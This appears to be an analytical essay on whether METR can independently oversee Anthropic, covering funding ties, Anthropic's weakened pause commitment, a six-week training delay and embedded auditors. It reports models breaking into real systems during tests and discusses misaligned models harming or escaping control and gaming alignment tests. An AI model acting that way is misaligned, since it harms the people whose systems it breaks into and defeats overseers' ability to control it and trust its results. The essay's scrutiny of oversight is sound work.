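METR accepts no payment from labs for its evaluations. It relies on donations, and now refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies. Barnes, METR's founder and one of the October reviewers, described an earlier policy that allowed such donations if they came from people other than senior decision-makers and made up less than half of METR's funding. METR still accepts free access to models and free tokens, the units of text for which labs charge customers. METR says its policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose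 the rest in its reports.

Gyges (2026) answered his title question, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, with a flat no. He pointed out that free tokens are worth a lot of money even if METR never sells them. He also traced $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND program that Coefficient Giving had paid for. Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient's former chief executive, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky also co-wrote the pilot report that METR reviewed in 2025.

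Gyges's best evidence is METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some lab staff. He argued that accounting rules would disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing. METR also hires former lab researchers, who know where to look for problems but may have to judge old colleagues. The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment favored their side even when they were paid a flat amount, so refusing cash probably doesn't remove this kind of bias at METR.

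Gyges goes too far in places. He suspects that the RAND grant was a disguised gift from Coefficient but admits he can't prove it. He also wrote in September, before METR called Anthropic's report far from adequate. An evaluator who mainly wanted to please the company probably wouldn't have published that criticism.

His point about power is harder to answer. Anthropic controls METR's access, and METR can't do its best work from outside. If METR found something terrible, it would have to weigh publishing a harsh verdict against getting to see the next model. This could affect its judgment even if nobody at Anthropic threatened to end the arrangement. If METR's staff thought there was a 10% chance that a damning report would end their access, and that the access let them fix two serious problems a year, they could sincerely decide to soften a sentence for the good of the world, by much the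 same reasoning that led Nora to stay.

METR could make its agreement more informative by saying before its next review what evidence would lead it to reject Anthropic's conclusion. If it then found that evidence and still agreed, readers would know something had gone wrong.

### Promises that Anthropic changed

Anthropic made its most important public commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protections it will have in place as its models become more dangerous. In the first version, from 2023, the company specified in advance what would change its plans, saying it would pause training if its models' abilities got ahead of its safety measures.

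The February 2026 revision ended Anthropic's promise to pause on its own regardless of what its rivals did. The company kept some measures it would take alone, listed others it thought the whole industry should take, and committed to publishing regular risk reports. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their chance to do research on the best models. It had hoped that other companies and governments would adopt similar limits, but too few had.

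By Ngo's standards, this is much better than silence, since Anthropic changed the text openly and gave its reasons. But critics such as Zarkesh count this among several changes that all let the company move faster. People could also have foreseen the reason it gave in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors. Either the company always meant to pause only if others did too, in which case the original promise misled people who joined or praised it because of that promise, or it once meant to pause alone and gave up the promise when keeping it was about to become expensive.

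An outsider can't easily tell which happened, but the policy's later history offers a way to check. Anthropic says it has since updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for chemical and biological weapons. A company that was honestly learning would probably find some of its old limits too loose and others too strict. Someone could list every revision since 2023, note how close the models were to each limit at the time, and count how many changes made things harder for the company. The rise in the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" would count as evidence of honest learning.

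Anthropic's position on advancing the frontier was never as exact. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, the company said it generally didn't publish work on making models more capable because it didn't want to speed up progress. This policy didn't restrict building more capable models. Ngo claims that Amodei originally meant to keep Anthropic from advancing capabilities, but the company didn't discuss that intention much in public, so it is hard to say exactly when Anthropic broke with it.

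In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he founded Anthropic to start a "Race to the Top", in which other labs would copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He admits that this strategy involves a real tension, because it works better for the company in the lead, but being ahead also speeds up the field. He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension, and that its theory of change remains the same.

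That may well be true, but the theory fits almost anything Anthropic might have done. Amodei thinks the approach works to some extent even for companies that aren't leading, so Anthropic could have been setting an example if it had stayed a year behind its rivals, and it sets a more powerful one when it leads. The company's attitude to the frontier can therefore reverse without the theory changing, and people who joined because of the old attitude learn nothing from hearing that the theory is the same.

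Amodei believes AI can be built safely and offers one condition for stopping: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This condition depends on a belief inside the company, and Kulveit expects money and colleagues to change such beliefs. Amodei could name evidence that would change his mind, such as a finding by METR that a new model is both misaligned and capable of escaping control. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

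### A six-week delay

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks because the company had decided that its alignment and its protection of the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) weren't good enough for the next generation. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The announcement came eleven days after the shares began trading.

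Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads a rival by three months, losing six weeks could cut that lead nearly in half.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, asked how much the delay would slow the arrival of dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days, but thinks the model behind it slightly underestimates the slowdown. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can start the later run with better methods.

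Both men could be right, because Amodei was describing what Anthropic gives up by delaying and Lifland was describing what the world gains. The delay is therefore a good example of how a sacrifice can mislead. Readers who follow Ngo's advice to judge people by what they give up would be impressed by the six weeks, though the two or three days matter more to anyone mainly interested in safety.

Another of Amodei's measures sounds smaller but may do more. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic did this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These forecasts are very uncertain, but Lifland's group wants AI research to pause as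 soon as possible, so it has no reason to overstate the effect of a lab's half-measures.

The delay is still some evidence of sincerity. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had made other sacrifices, such as the transfer of researchers that Zarkesh praised. But Amodei says that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. If he is right, being careful brings Anthropic better staff, which offsets part of what it gives up.

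### What access and audits can fix

Preparing for outside review by METR led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a set that the scan had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

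In a June progress report, METR (2026) said that deeper access in one project had also let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats it had needed before. METR prefers to assess a whole company periodically, because the usual reviews cover one model at its public release, and a misaligned model could do harm inside the company before then.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. Six METR staff got company equipment and desks, but Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). This is an improvement on the terms of the misalignment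 review, which allowed Anthropic to block publication altogether.

Six people are still few for a company of about 5,300, but they are already a large share of METR's staff of about 35. Deeper access also creates a new problem, because the more secrets reviewers see, the more evidence they may have to leave out. Anthropic redacted nothing from the lightweight October review, but it redacted most of the best evidence from the far more thorough November review. Readers of the November review have to take METR's word for much of it, which again raises the question of METR's independence.

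Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of auditing is premature. An accountant can check whether a company's cash matches its books, but labs don't make standardized claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training just taught the models to do well on them. She would rather companies published the evidence so that many people can argue over it. This would also reduce the need to trust a single small reviewer, although some of the evidence could help rivals or criminals.

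From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. It is the first American state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The requirement addresses part of Gyges's complaint, because a lab can't end the audits if it dislikes a report. But much will depend on whether labs pick and pay the auditors. If they do, the auditors will have a client to keep happy, and in Moore and colleagues' experiment, even an imaginary client made experienced auditors somewhat more lenient. The rule could also help METR and similar groups if it gave them a legal right to enter, so that they no longer needed the company's permission.

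An auditor can also check a company only against the promises it has made. In 2025 an auditor could have asked whether Anthropic's safety measures had fallen behind its models and, if so, why it was still training. After the February revision, an auditor would find no broken promise if the company kept training because its rivals had. Lawmakers could write some of the limits themselves. Short of that, they could require a company to give several months' notice before it weakens a commitment and to publish an outside reviewer's opinion of its reasons, so that it would have to defend the change before benefiting from it.
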